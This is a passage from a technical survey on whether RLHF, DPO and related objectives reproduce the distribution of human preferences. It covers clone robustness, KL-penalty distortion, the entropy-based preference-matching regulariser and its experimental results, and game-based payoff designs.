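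Even the reward model captures the size of each majority only if its training labels preserve it. When several people label the same pair, Xiao, Shi and colleagues recommend replacing their votes with a single majority verdict. The fitted reward then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, so a Condorcet winner always comes first. This is a sensible way to find a winner, but it discards the vote shares that preference matching needs. In the first town, the labels would show no dissent, so with no penalty on large rewards the softmax would approach 100% for A. Halpern and colleagues write that many prominent projects reduce their labels to majority votes, treating the disagreement as noise.

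### Answers with more than one wording

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed list of distinct responses. But a language model can word the same answer in many ways, and this changes the target even when preferences fit the BTL model perfectly. Suppose people split 50/50 between "coffee" and "tea". Now add "a cup of tea", which everyone likes exactly as much as "tea". Each pairwise preference is 0.5, so a matching policy gives each response a probability of one third. The total probability of tea rises from one half to two thirds, although nobody's taste has changed.

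Economists know this objection to Luce's Choice Axiom as the red-bus/blue-bus problem. Suppose half of a city's commuters drive and half take a red bus. If the bus company adds an identical blue bus, the drivers have no reason to switch. But under the axiom, the odds between the car and the red bus stay even, so if the two buses are equally popular, the car's share falls to a third. Yellott's argument for the axiom avoids this problem because it duplicates every option the same number of times.

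Some answers can be worded in more ways than others. If tea had 1,000 wordings and coffee had 10, and all of them were equally popular, a matching policy would answer tea 99% of the time.

First-choice shares are less affected by added wordings. Tea drinkers may split among the wordings of tea, but together they still make up half the population. Kim and colleagues' method loses this advantage because it works from comparisons. The limit u is 0.5 for "coffee", "tea" and "a cup of tea", so each gets a third of the answers and tea's total again rises to two thirds. According to Halpern and colleagues, the Nash solution is safe against exact copies, but a near-copy can change it, however similar it is. For example, if coffee and tea tie, a new wording of tea that 50.1% of people prefer to each of them gets every answer.

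Duplicates can also distort the fitted rewards. Suppose 60% of people prefer coffee to tea, 55% prefer coffee to milk and 70% prefer tea to milk. Coffee's average win rate is 57.5% and tea's is 55%, so coffee gets the higher reward. If milk is listed under two wordings, it counts twice as an opponent. Coffee's average then falls to 56.7% and tea's rises to 60%, so tea gets the higher reward.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, aim to prevent this. They call a reward-fitting method robust to approximate clones if adding a near-duplicate of a response barely changes the rewards of the other responses and gives the duplicate almost the same reward as the original. They prove that standard reward fitting with a small penalty on large rewards is not robust in this sense.

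Their remedy weights each response by how unusual it is. They represent responses as points in a space where similar responses lie close together. A response's weight is the fraction of the space that is nearer to it than to any other response in the data. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. In one of their examples, a response in a corner of a square has a weight of 0.375. After they add a near-duplicate, the pair's weights are 0.025 and 0.395, a total of 0.42, so the duplicate adds little influence.

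Procaccia and colleagues proved that the weighted method is robust to approximate clones (near-duplicate responses), provided that people's opinions change gradually with distance in the space. They illustrated this with descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and judged them as three types of reader, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. With standard fitting, adding near-duplicates to the data changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art. The weighted method gave roughly the same rewards with and without the near-duplicates. The experiment used one prompt and simulated readers, and the researchers say it doesn't show how often near-duplicates cause trouble in practice.

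Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee also depends on how distance between responses is measured. "Have some tea" and "Don't have any tea" share most of their words, but a measure that placed them close together would break the assumption that people have similar opinions of similar responses.

Even with stable rewards, preference matching can produce unstable shares. In the coffee and tea example, all the rewards are equal before and after the new wording of tea appears, but the softmax still moves tea from a half to two thirds. One fix would be to use the weights in the target as well, making each response's probability proportional to its weight times exp(r). If coffee and tea each occupied half the space, "coffee" would have weight ½ and the two wordings of tea would share the other half, so tea would keep its 50%. The target would then depend on a judgement about which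 responses count as the same answer. "Green tea" could be another way of saying tea or a third drink, and preferences alone don't determine which.

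## Why standard RLHF and DPO miss the target

Standard training usually fails to match the distribution of human preferences, even when that target is clear. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A, 30% prefer response B, and the reward model has learned this split exactly. The reward gap is log(70/30), or about 0.85, and a matching policy gives A 70% of the time. Maximising expected reward without a penalty gives A every time, as it would for any majority. The KL penalty in RLHF spreads probability across both responses, but rarely in a 70/30 split.

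### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, RLHF maximises E[ r(y) ] − β KL( π ‖ π_ref ). Dividing this by β doesn't change which policy is best. If r(y)/β is written as the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the whole objective becomes one average over responses drawn from the policy:

E[ log( π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) − log π(y) ]

The values π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, so they aren't probabilities yet. Let Z be their sum. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution,

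π_RLHF(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

and the objective becomes log Z − KL( π ‖ π_RLHF ). Z doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π_RLHF. That distribution is therefore the best policy, and any method that fully optimises the objective has to end up there.

Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B removes Z:

π(A) / π(B) = [ π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ] × [ P(A ≻ B) / P(B ≻ A) ]^(1/β)

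The policy's odds are the human odds raised to the power 1/β, times the reference model's odds. A policy that matched human preferences would have odds equal to the human odds.

### Two sources of error

The table applies this formula to the 70/30 split.

| Reference model (A/B) | β | Best policy (A/B) |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1 | 70/30 |
| 90/10 | 1 | 95/5 |
| 20/80 | 1 | 37/63 |
| 50/50 | 2 | 60/40 |
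| 50/50 | 0.1 | 99.98/0.02 |

One error comes from the reference model. If it already favours A by 9 to 1, the policy's odds are 9 × 7/3 = 21, which exaggerates the size of the majority. If it favours B by 4 to 1, the policy outputs B most of the time, although most people prefer A. The other error comes from β, which flattens the human odds when it is above 1 and sharpens them when it is below 1. At β = 0.1, the formula raises 7/3 to the tenth power, which is about 4,800.

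The trained model is guaranteed to match people's preferences only when β = 1 and the reference model is uniform. At other values of β, the errors from β and the reference model could cancel, but only by coincidence. At β = 0.1, for instance, the reference model would have to favour B by about 2,000 to 1. A uniform reference model isn't practical, because almost all strings of tokens are gibberish. Developers need the reference model to keep the text readable, but the trained model also inherits its biases.

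β is usually set far below 1, between 0.01 and 0.1 according to Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. They derive the same formula and calculate that, if the reference model favors neither answer, an 80/20 split becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001% at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01, even a 51/49 split becomes 98/2.

These figures assume that the reward gaps are the right size. Xiao and colleagues note that β can correct a badly scaled reward model. If every gap were twice as large as it should be, β = 2 would restore the right odds. They also say that reward models typically overfit their training comparisons. Overfitting tends to make the gaps too large, so a small β would usually make the error worse.

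Sharpening can also be useful. If everyone prefers A but labellers make mistakes 30% of the time, the policy should always give A. Slocum and colleagues suggest that one reason their more diverse models lost quality when they pushed diversity too far is that much of the disagreement in the training data may have been noise. Comparison data alone doesn't show whether a 30% minority of labels comes from people who prefer B or from labelling mistakes.

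The reward model in the example is perfect, so bad data did not cause the errors in the table. A developer can recruit different labellers if the current ones are unrepresentative, and collect more comparisons to deal with overfitting, but neither step changes the formula for the best policy. Xiao and colleagues therefore call the problem an algorithmic bias, and they propose changing the objective.

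### Why DPO has the same problem

DPO aims at the same policy as RLHF. Solving the formula above for the reward gives

r(y) = β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z

The BTL model uses only the difference between two rewards, so β log Z cancels. DPO substitutes the rest into the usual reward-model loss and adjusts the policy to fit the comparisons. With many comparisons that split 70/30, the loss is smallest when

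β [ log( π(A)/π(B) ) − log( π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) ) ] = log(7/3)

This is the same odds formula, written in logarithms. With β = 1 and a reference model at 90/10, the best DPO policy is therefore about 95/5. That policy fits the comparisons perfectly, because its odds of 21 are 7/3 times the reference model's odds of 9, so a low DPO loss is not evidence that a policy matches human preferences.

With little data, DPO can end up even further from the human preference distribution. Raheja and Pochhi point out that its implicit KL constraint holds only at the optimum, not during training, which makes overfitting easier. With only one label per pair, the loss again pushes the policy towards a 100/0 split, whatever the value of β.

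### Stopping early

Developers can also stop training before it reaches the optimum. Xiao and colleagues report that OpenAI appears to have done this, based on a public talk. They object that the training target remains biased no matter when training stops.

Training moves the policy from the reference model towards the best policy, so stopping early could help if the policy passes the 70% target on the way. In the example, with an even reference model and β = 0.1, the policy goes from 50% to 99.98% and passes 70%. With a reference model at 90/10 and β = 1, it goes from 90% to 95% and never passes 70%. With a reference model at 20/80 and the same β, it goes from 20% to 37%, so stopping early leaves it further from the target.

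In an idealised version of training, stopping at the right time could even match every pair at once. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes learning in which the log ratio of two responses' probabilities changes linearly. If the rate of change is proportional to the reward gap, stopping early has the same effect as raising β. Early stopping can then undo the sharpening, but not the reference model's biases. Real training also shares weights between prompts, so different prompts may need different stopping points.

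### Replacing the KL divergence

KL belongs to a family of measures called f-divergences:

D_f( π ‖ π_ref ) = Σ π_ref(y) f( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the standard penalty, and f(u) = −log u gives the forward KL divergence, KL( π_ref ‖ π ), which becomes infinite if the policy assigns zero probability to a response that the reference model sometimes produces.

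No smooth, strictly convex f removes the reference model's influence. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the score, so r(y) − β f′( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) must be the same for every response the policy gives. If people are split 50/50 between A and B, the two responses have equal rewards, so the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) must also be equal for both. If the reference model splits 90/10 between A and B, the policy does too, whatever the value of β.

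Xiao and colleagues reach the same conclusion. They add that RLHF's KL penalty reproduces the preferences exactly when the reference model is uniform and β = 1, but other f-divergences do not. Forward KL, for example, turns the 70/30 split into 68/32 under the same conditions.

Forward KL reduces the sharpening, giving 94/6 instead of 99.98/0.02 with an even reference model and β = 0.1. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) recommends other f-divergences for keeping answers diverse in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether each answer is correct. Diversity there means finding several correct solutions, in any proportions. Even for that purpose, *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) finds that a forward KL penalty still fails when rewards are very large.

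### Preference collapse

A small β can cause preference collapse, where a minority preference gets almost no probability, as in the last row of the table. An extreme reference model can also cause it, because the formula multiplies by the reference model's probabilities. If the reference model assigns B zero probability, the trained policy does too, no matter how many people prefer B.

Xiao and colleagues checked whether real reference models are this extreme, using two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For each prompt, they generated two responses at random and calculated the first one's share of the pair's total probability under the reference model. These shares clustered near 0 and 1, while the reward model's preferences on the same pairs were much more evenly spread.

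They aren't sure of the cause but suspect length, because a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, which tends to shrink exponentially as the response gets longer. If every token had a probability of one half, a 20-token response would be about 1,000 times less likely than a 10-token one. Even if 70% of people preferred the longer response, the best policy at β = 1 would choose it over the shorter one only 0.2% of the time.

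This is good evidence of a large bias between individual texts, but weaker evidence that minority opinions disappear. There are far more possible long responses than short ones, so an opinion can be common even if each long response that expresses it is rare. A model could recommend tea 30% of the time, spread over thousands of wordings, and still produce extreme shares for almost every pair of texts.

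### Does the KL penalty cause collapse or prevent it?

Researchers disagree about why RLHF and DPO miss the target. Slocum and colleagues attribute the problem to the KL penalty, because its coefficient β sets both how strongly training rewards varied answers and how strongly it favours answers that are likely under the reference model. A developer who raises β to get more variety therefore also keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

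*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes mode collapse to the expected reward and says the KL penalty only counteracts the pressure it creates. Raheja and Pochhi define preference collapse as the result of having no KL penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents a proof that the penalty prevents collapse, because the optimal policy gives nonzero probability to every response that the reference model does.

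These positions are mostly compatible, because they compare the penalty with different things. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability and preferences split 70/30 in favor of A, B gets nothing without a penalty, 0.02% at β = 0.1, and its full 30% at β = 1. The penalty does work against collapse, but at the usual strength it keeps B's probability only barely above zero, which is of little use to the people who prefer B.

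Another explanation is the direction of the divergence that RLHF minimises. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this divergence as mode-seeking, meaning that a policy can settle on one likely kind of answer and ignore the others. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the bigger problem is the optimum itself. With a weak penalty, the best policy concentrates on one kind of answer, so successful training produces collapse. The derivation above supports this argument if the model can represent the best policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that if it can't, a small β pushes it towards collapsed policies that it can represent.

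The training process can also cause collapse that the formula doesn't explain. GX-Chen and colleagues note that when two answers have equal rewards, the best policy keeps the reference model's ratio between them at any β. But *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyses a simplified model of training with no penalty, in which the most likely correct answer gradually takes all the probability. This happens even though the reward doesn't favour that answer over other correct ones.

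### Evidence from trained models

Experiments support both parts of the formula. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) trained Llama-3.1 to favour one side of everyday value questions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. At β = 0.2, the trained side was the more likely answer on 52% of new questions. This rose to 69% at β = 0.05 and to between 86% and 96% at β = 0.02 or below. (The paper uses β for the reciprocal of the β used here.) At β = 0.1, on four of the six value dimensions, the model still favoured its original side, whichever side it was trained towards.

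However, the preference labels in these runs were unanimous, so a matching policy would also have moved entirely to the trained side. The runs show how the reference model and β affect the result, but not how much RLHF exaggerates a 70% majority. The models also put less than half of their probability on the two answer options, which makes the percentages less reliable.

Much of the narrowing can happen before preference training starts. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed two versions of the open model Olmo 3 through training and measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. The version trained on reasoning examples from just two other models lost 62% of its original diversity in supervised fine-tuning and 4% in DPO. The version with more varied training data lost 38% in fine-tuning and another 23%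 in DPO. Fine-tuning produces the reference model, so any narrowing at that stage carries over into the best policy for RLHF and DPO.

Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss remained when they compared only correct answers. It was 38% on a set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following instructions. They had no such check for questions of opinion, where the reasoning-trained version lost even more diversity than average. On PRISM, a collection of prompts about contested topics, it lost 78% of its diversity.

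## The regulariser that makes reward training match

The KL penalty pulls the best policy away from the target, so Xiao and colleagues looked for a replacement regulariser (an extra term that a developer adds to the reward) that would make the matching policy score highest. Essentially only −log π(y) does this, the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives the response y. Its average over the policy's responses is the policy's entropy.

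### Deriving the regulariser

Take one prompt with k possible responses. Let π_i be the probability of response i, r_i its reward, and R an unknown function of the response's probability. Training maximises

Σ π_i ( r_i + R(π_i) )

while keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't raise the total, so every response must have the same derivative:

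r_i + R(π_i) + π_i R′(π_i) = constant

For the policy to match, this condition has to hold at the target distribution. The PL formula gives π*_i = exp(r_i) / Σ exp(r_j). Taking logarithms gives r_i = log π*_i + c, where c is the logarithm of the sum. Substituting this for r_i and collecting the constants on one side leaves

R(π) + π R′(π) = −log π + constant

The regulariser has to work whatever people happen to prefer, so the equation must hold for every π between 0 and 1. Differentiating removes the constant:

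π R″ + 2R′ + 1/π = 0

Xiao and colleagues call this the preference matching differential equation. It is easy to solve, because π R″ + 2R′ is the second derivative of πR, so (πR)″ = −1/π. One integration gives (πR)′ = −log π + a, and another gives πR = −π log π + (a + 1)π + b. Dividing by π and renaming the constants gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

The argument works only if there are at least three possible responses. Any two probabilities that add up to less than 1 can then occur in the same target, so the constant must be the same for all values of π. With only two responses, other regularisers also work, such as −log π + 3π − 2π², because 3π − 2π² averages exactly 1 under every policy. A language model has far more than two possible responses, so this exception doesn't matter in practice.

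The derivation shows what a matching regulariser must look like, but not yet that it works. For that, set both constants to zero and substitute r = log π* + c into the objective:

E[ r(y) − log π(y) ] = E[ log π*(y) − log π(y) ] + c = c − KL( π ‖ π* )

The divergence is zero only when the policy equals the target, so the target is the only best policy. In the breakfast example, if each reward is the logarithm of the target probability, c is 0. The target then scores 0, an even split among the drinks scores −0.07, and always answering "coffee" scores −0.69.

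The constants don't change which policy is best. C₁ adds the same amount to every policy's score. The C₂ term contributes π × C₂/π = C₂ for each of the k responses, so it adds kC₂ to the score of any policy that gives every response some probability. In practice, developers estimate the average from sampled responses, and a sampled response with probability 10⁻²⁰ would add 10²⁰ × C₂ to the estimate. Xiao and colleagues set C₂ to zero in their experiments. They choose C₁ so that the average reward is zero, which helps keep training stable.

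They also consider regularisers that depend on the response itself as well as its probability. This gives almost no extra freedom, because C₂ can differ between responses but C₁ must be the same for all of them. The KL penalty at β = 1 is −log π(y) + log π_ref(y). Here log π_ref(y) takes the place of C₁, so the penalty gives matching only if the reference model is uniform.

The matching objective can also be read as protection against errors in the reward. Xiao and colleagues show that it is equivalent to a contest in which an adversary changes the rewards, within a fixed limit, to hurt the policy. If a policy always answers "coffee", the adversary only has to lower the reward for coffee. The adversary's best move against the matching policy is to make all the rewards equal, and then no other policy would do better.

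### A fixed weight on entropy

Researchers added entropy to rewards long before the work on preference matching. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning maximises E[r] + w H(π), where developers tune the weight w, often to encourage a system to explore. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) derives the optimal policy under this objective for language models, which is proportional to exp(r/w). The weight therefore acts as β does in standard RLHF with a uniform reference model, and the policy matches preferences only when w = 1.

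Xiao and colleagues therefore describe their objective as free of tuning. That is true if the reward gaps are the right size. If a developer doubts this, they still have to choose the weight, because it can correct badly scaled rewards just as β can.

### Changing the reward instead

Standard RLHF can also match, KL penalty included, if the developer changes the reward. Its best policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(reward/β), so the developer can replace r(y) with

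β ( r(y) − log π_ref(y) )

Dividing by β and exponentiating gives exp(r(y))/π_ref(y). The reference model then cancels, and the policy is proportional to exp(r(y)).

For example, suppose people split 70/30 between A and B, the reference model splits 90/10, and β is 0.1. If r is the logarithm of each human share, the corrected rewards are −0.025 for A and 0.110 for B. B gets the higher reward, although most people prefer A, because the reference model gives B much less than its human share. Training then lowers the odds of A over B from 9 to 7/3, which matches the human split.

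This is the same objective as before, because the log π_ref terms in the reward and the penalty cancel, leaving β E[ r − log π ]. The correction might suit a developer whose software already includes the KL penalty, but it removes the penalty's protection. For example, a string of tokens with reference probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰ gets a bonus of 230β, which cancels the penalty for producing it.

### Choice models without exponentials

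The PL model turns rewards into choice probabilities with the exponential function. Xiao and colleagues also consider a more general model in which people choose y with probability g(r(y)) / Σ g(r(y′)), for some positive, increasing function g. The same derivation leads them to the equation

π R″ + 2R′ + 1/g′(g⁻¹(π)) = 0

and to the regulariser

R(π) = −g⁻¹(π) + C₁ + ( G(g⁻¹(π)) + C₂ ) / π

where G is an integral of g. When g is the exponential function, this reduces to −log π plus the two constant terms.

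For functions other than the exponential, the result needs a condition that the published theorem omits. The proof assumes that r = g⁻¹(π*) + c, with the same c for every response. This is always true for the exponential, because multiplying all the values of g by a constant adds a constant to all the rewards. For other functions, it is generally true only if the values of g already add up to 1.

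Suppose that g(r) = r and the rewards for coffee, tea and milk are 5, 3 and 2. The choice model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Ignoring constants, the formula gives R = −π/2, and the best policy with that regulariser is to answer "coffee" every time. Dividing the rewards by their sum, 10, leaves the choice probabilities unchanged and makes the best policy match them. But for a language model, nobody can add up the rewards over every possible response.

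The developer can more simply train on log g(r) with the ordinary regulariser, −log π, and no rescaling. This works because g(r) equals exp(log g(r)), so the general model is the PL model with log g(r) as the reward. Changing g therefore doesn't extend matching to new kinds of preference, although Xiao and colleagues hope that a better g might fit people's preferences more closely. A different g could still make the rewards easier for a network to learn.

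Xiao, Shi and colleagues' result about RLHF applies to the softmax of the fitted reward but not to the trained policy. The new regulariser extends the result to the trained policy by making that softmax the best policy, whether or not the preferences fit the BTL model.

### Why plain matching fails on text

Xiao and colleagues trained real models with this objective, which they call preference matching RLHF, and the models wrote poor text. They measured perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of a text's token probabilities. A perplexity of 7 corresponds to choosing evenly among seven tokens at each step. On 12,500 test samples, OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of about 7 after standard RLHF and 2,343.56 after preference matching RLHF. Llama-2-7B did much better, with 5.48 after standard RLHF and 7.15 after preference matching RLHF, but it still sometimes failed to write natural sentences.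 One sample output consists mostly of the word "thank" repeated.

Xiao and colleagues suspect that the cause is the number of meaningless strings. With OPT-1.3B's vocabulary, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible strings of ten tokens. Suppose that 10²⁰ of them make sense, and that the reward model scores each sensible string 10 points above each meaningless one. In a direct comparison, the sensible string would win 99.995% of the time. But there are so many meaningless strings that a matching policy would produce a sensible one less than once in 10²² answers. For half of all answers to be sensible, the gap would have to be about 62 points, and no realistic number of human comparisons could train a reward model to produce a gap that large.

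If this is the cause, better training wouldn't help, because the matching policy over all strings would itself produce mostly gibberish. The repeated "thank" doesn't quite fit this explanation, since a policy spread over random strings would rarely repeat one word. The optimiser may also have found strings that the reward model scores too highly.

### Matching only on plausible responses

To fix this, Xiao and colleagues restrict matching to a set M of responses that read like natural language. Responses in M keep the regulariser −log π(y), while those outside it get −log( π(y)/ε ), where ε is a small positive number that makes the penalty heavy. The best policy is then proportional to exp(r(y)) inside M and to ε exp(r(y)) outside it. The probabilities of any two responses inside M have the right ratio, whichever set the developer chooses as M. As ε approaches zero, the policy stops producing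 responses outside M.

The experiments use the reference model to define both parts. M contains the responses with π_ref(y) ≥ α, for some threshold α, and ε is π_ref(y) itself. The objective for a response is therefore:

- r(y) − log π(y), if π_ref(y) ≥ α
- r(y) − log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ), if π_ref(y) < α

The expression for unlikely responses is the standard RLHF objective with β = 1. Xiao and colleagues call the combination conditional preference matching RLHF. They concede that using the reference model to judge which text is natural is somewhat arbitrary.

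The threshold can also work against minority views, since an opinion that the reference model rarely expresses can do worse under the conditional method than under standard RLHF. Suppose people split evenly between two one-word answers, "coffee" and "tea", and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.05. If α is 0.1, coffee falls inside M and tea outside it. Coffee's weight in the best policy is then 1 and tea's is 0.05, so the policy gives coffee 20 times as often as tea. Standard RLHF with β = 1 would give it 12 times as often.

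### Whole responses or single tokens

Xiao and colleagues define α as a threshold on the probability of a whole response and test values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. These values would exclude almost everything a language model writes. At most ten responses to a prompt can have a probability of 0.1 or more, and a response of 100 tokens reaches 0.1 only if its tokens have an average probability of about 0.98. With a more typical token probability of 0.2, the response has a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁰. So M would usually be empty, and the conditional method would then be the same as standard RLHF.

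The experiments probably applied the threshold to one token at a time, since their results differ clearly from standard RLHF. The reported entropies also suggest this. In one setting, responses averaged 254 tokens and the entropy was 0.79. That is a reasonable average per token, but as the entropy of whole responses it would mean little more variety than an even choice between two fixed answers.

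A threshold on tokens changes what the method aims at. Tokens below α keep the KL penalty and the others don't, so the best policy is proportional to

exp(r(y)) × (the product of π_ref over the tokens of y that fall below α)

Two responses have the right ratio only if these products are equal, as they are when neither contains a token below the threshold. This will be rare for long texts, so the theorem about exact matching inside M doesn't directly cover what the experiments seem to have done.

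### Experiments on two small models

Xiao and colleagues ran their experiments on full-hh-rlhf, a public dataset of human preferences with 112,000 training examples. They used 20% of it to fine-tune the reference model, 40% to train the reward model and 40% for reinforcement learning. Their definition of matching covers only prompts that are questions of taste, but they didn't limit the prompts in the experiments this way.

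To measure success, they introduce the preference matching divergence. For each test prompt, they generate two responses and calculate the share of the pair's total probability that the policy gives each one. They then use the BTL formula to calculate the reward model's shares. The divergence is KL( policy's shares ‖ reward model's shares ), averaged over the prompts, so a perfect match scores 0. If the reward model splits a pair evenly and the policy puts all its probability on one response, the pair scores 0.69.

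| Model | β | Standard RLHF | α = 0.5 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.33 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.57 | 1.46 | 1.58 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 | 1.62 | 1.57 | 1.71 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.09 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 1.10 |

The conditional method had a lower divergence than standard RLHF in all 18 comparisons, by between 7% and 41%, but the policies remained far from matching. Llama's lowest divergence at β = 1 was 1.57. A policy would get the same score by always giving one response whose probability under the reward model is only 21%.

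In their abstract, Xiao and colleagues report gains of 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT, but at different values of β. Llama's gain is the drop from 2.23 to 1.57 at β = 1, and OPT's is the drop from 1.16 to 0.68 at β = 0.1. At β = 1, the value the theory requires, OPT's best gain is 24%.

The difference matters because β also changes the target in these experiments. Xiao and colleagues divide the fitted reward by β before training, arguing that the result may be closer to people's true reward. They then measure the divergence from the rescaled reward. At β = 0.1, every reward gap is ten times its fitted size, so a fitted split of 70/30 becomes a target of 99.98/0.02. A policy could match that target perfectly and still almost never produce the response that had the 30% share. Because the target changes with β, divergences at different values of β aren't comparable.

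Even at β = 1, the measure compares the policy with the reward model, not with people's actual preferences. A low divergence shows that training preserved the reward model's preferences, as the regulariser is meant to do. If the reward model is wrong about what people prefer, a policy can have zero divergence and still misrepresent their preferences.

### Longer answers and lower entropy

The conditional method also changed the text in other ways. The next table compares standard RLHF (before the slash) with the conditional method at α = 0.3 (after it).

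| Model | β | Length in tokens | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 131 / 246 | 5.48 / 5.74 | 0.92 / 0.82 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.5 | 115 / 253 | 4.91 / 5.57 | 1.01 / 0.81 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 108 / 254 | 4.82 / 5.64 | 1.05 / 0.79 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 110 / 256 | 6.81 / 7.33 | 1.85 / 1.64 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.5 | 111 / 255 | 6.71 / 7.21 | 1.79 / 1.41 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 89 / 257 | 6.64 / 7.94 | 1.84 / 1.20 |

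At this threshold, the text stayed about as predictable as before. At α = 0.1 and β = 1, perplexity rose to 10.73 for Llama and 20.82 for OPT. Xiao and colleagues recommend thresholds between 0.3 and 0.5.

The answers roughly doubled in length or more, to almost exactly 256 tokens, which looks like a cap on output. The regulariser gives a reason to expect longer answers, because each extra token lowers the probability of the whole response and so raises −log π(y). Çağatan and Akgün point out that a model can increase this kind of bonus by writing more. In standard RLHF, the reference model's probability also falls with length, which offsets the effect. The conditional method has no such offset for tokens above the threshold.

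Length may also explain why entropy fell in all 18 comparisons, although the method adds entropy to the reward. Xiao and colleagues suggest that entropy fell because the method concentrates the policy on responses above the threshold. But if the figures are averages per token, the entropy of whole responses rose, as intended, because the answers grew longer even as they varied less at each token. For Llama at β = 1, multiplying length by entropy per token gives a rise from about 108 × 1.05 = 113 to 254 × 0.79 = 201.

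The change in length also makes the divergence harder to interpret. If unequal lengths cause the extreme probability ratios between responses, the ratios should become less extreme once nearly every answer reaches the length cap, whether or not the policy agrees better with the reward model. This may explain some of the improvement in the divergence, and a comparison at equal lengths would show how much.

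### A later test of entropy without a reference model

Xiao and colleagues expected preference matching to work better on larger models, but they tested it only on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Çağatan and Akgün later tried a related method on Pythia models of similar sizes (1B, 2.8B and 6.9B). They trained the models to summarise online posts, using an entropy bonus and no reference model. They then used GPT-4o mini to compare the models' summaries with existing ones from the dataset.

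The main problem was over-optimisation, in which a model's reward keeps rising while its output gets worse. All three models over-optimised at every entropy weight tested when trained at a learning rate where RLHF with a KL penalty worked well. The 1B and 6.9B models trained stably at a tenth of that rate. The 1B model did about as well with the entropy weight set to zero, so its stability didn't come from the entropy bonus. The 2.8B model over-optimised even at a twentieth of the original rate and never beat its starting model.

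Çağatan and Akgün offer an explanation that also applies to plain preference matching. When a policy drifts from the reference model, the KL penalty grows and pulls it back. An entropy bonus doesn't pull it back, because the bonus grows as a response becomes less likely, whether or not the response makes sense. They ran each setting only once, so the odd result for the middle-sized model could be due to chance, but the drift appeared consistently.

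Their experiment measured the quality of summaries, not agreement with a distribution of preferences, so it doesn't test whether matching is achievable. To stop the models from writing ever longer summaries, they also divided the entropy bonus by the length of the response, which moves the best policy a long way from matching. For two responses of equal length, the best policy's odds are the human odds raised to the power of the length divided by the entropy weight. With 30-token summaries and a weight of 1, a 70/30 preference would become odds of about 10¹¹ to 1.

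## Payoffs for games: two designs that match and a proof of impossibility

Preference matching RLHF changes the regulariser. In game-based training, a developer can also change the payoff. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) uses the pairwise preference itself as the payoff, but Shi and colleagues see no reason to limit the choice to that. They apply a function Ψ to every preference before the game starts:

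max over π, min over π′, of E[ Ψ( P(y ≻ y′) ) ]

Users would get the first player's policy. Setting Ψ(t) = t gives NLHF without KL penalties. Another natural choice is the log-odds, Ψ(t) = log( t/(1 − t) ). Under the BTL model this equals r(y) − r(y′), so the opponent only subtracts an amount that the first player can't influence. The first player's best strategy is then to maximise expected reward, as in RLHF without a KL penalty.

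### Payoffs that follow the majority

Assuming that no two responses tie, Shi and colleagues prove that the game is Condorcet consistent if and only if

- Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(½) for every t above ½, and
- Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for every t below ½.

The breakfast example, where coffee is the Condorcet winner, shows why these conditions are enough. Always answering "coffee" earns at least Ψ(½) against any opponent. A policy that sometimes answers "tea" or "milk" earns less than Ψ(½) against an opponent that always answers "coffee", so its worst case is lower. The argument depends only on which answer wins each pairwise vote, so Ψ doesn't have to be increasing. A payoff of 5 for winning 51% of the vote and 1 for winning 99% would lead to the same policy.

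The BTL model always yields a Condorcet winner unless the top responses tie. Every payoff that meets the two conditions therefore makes the policy collapse to one response. Both the raw preference and the log-odds meet these conditions.

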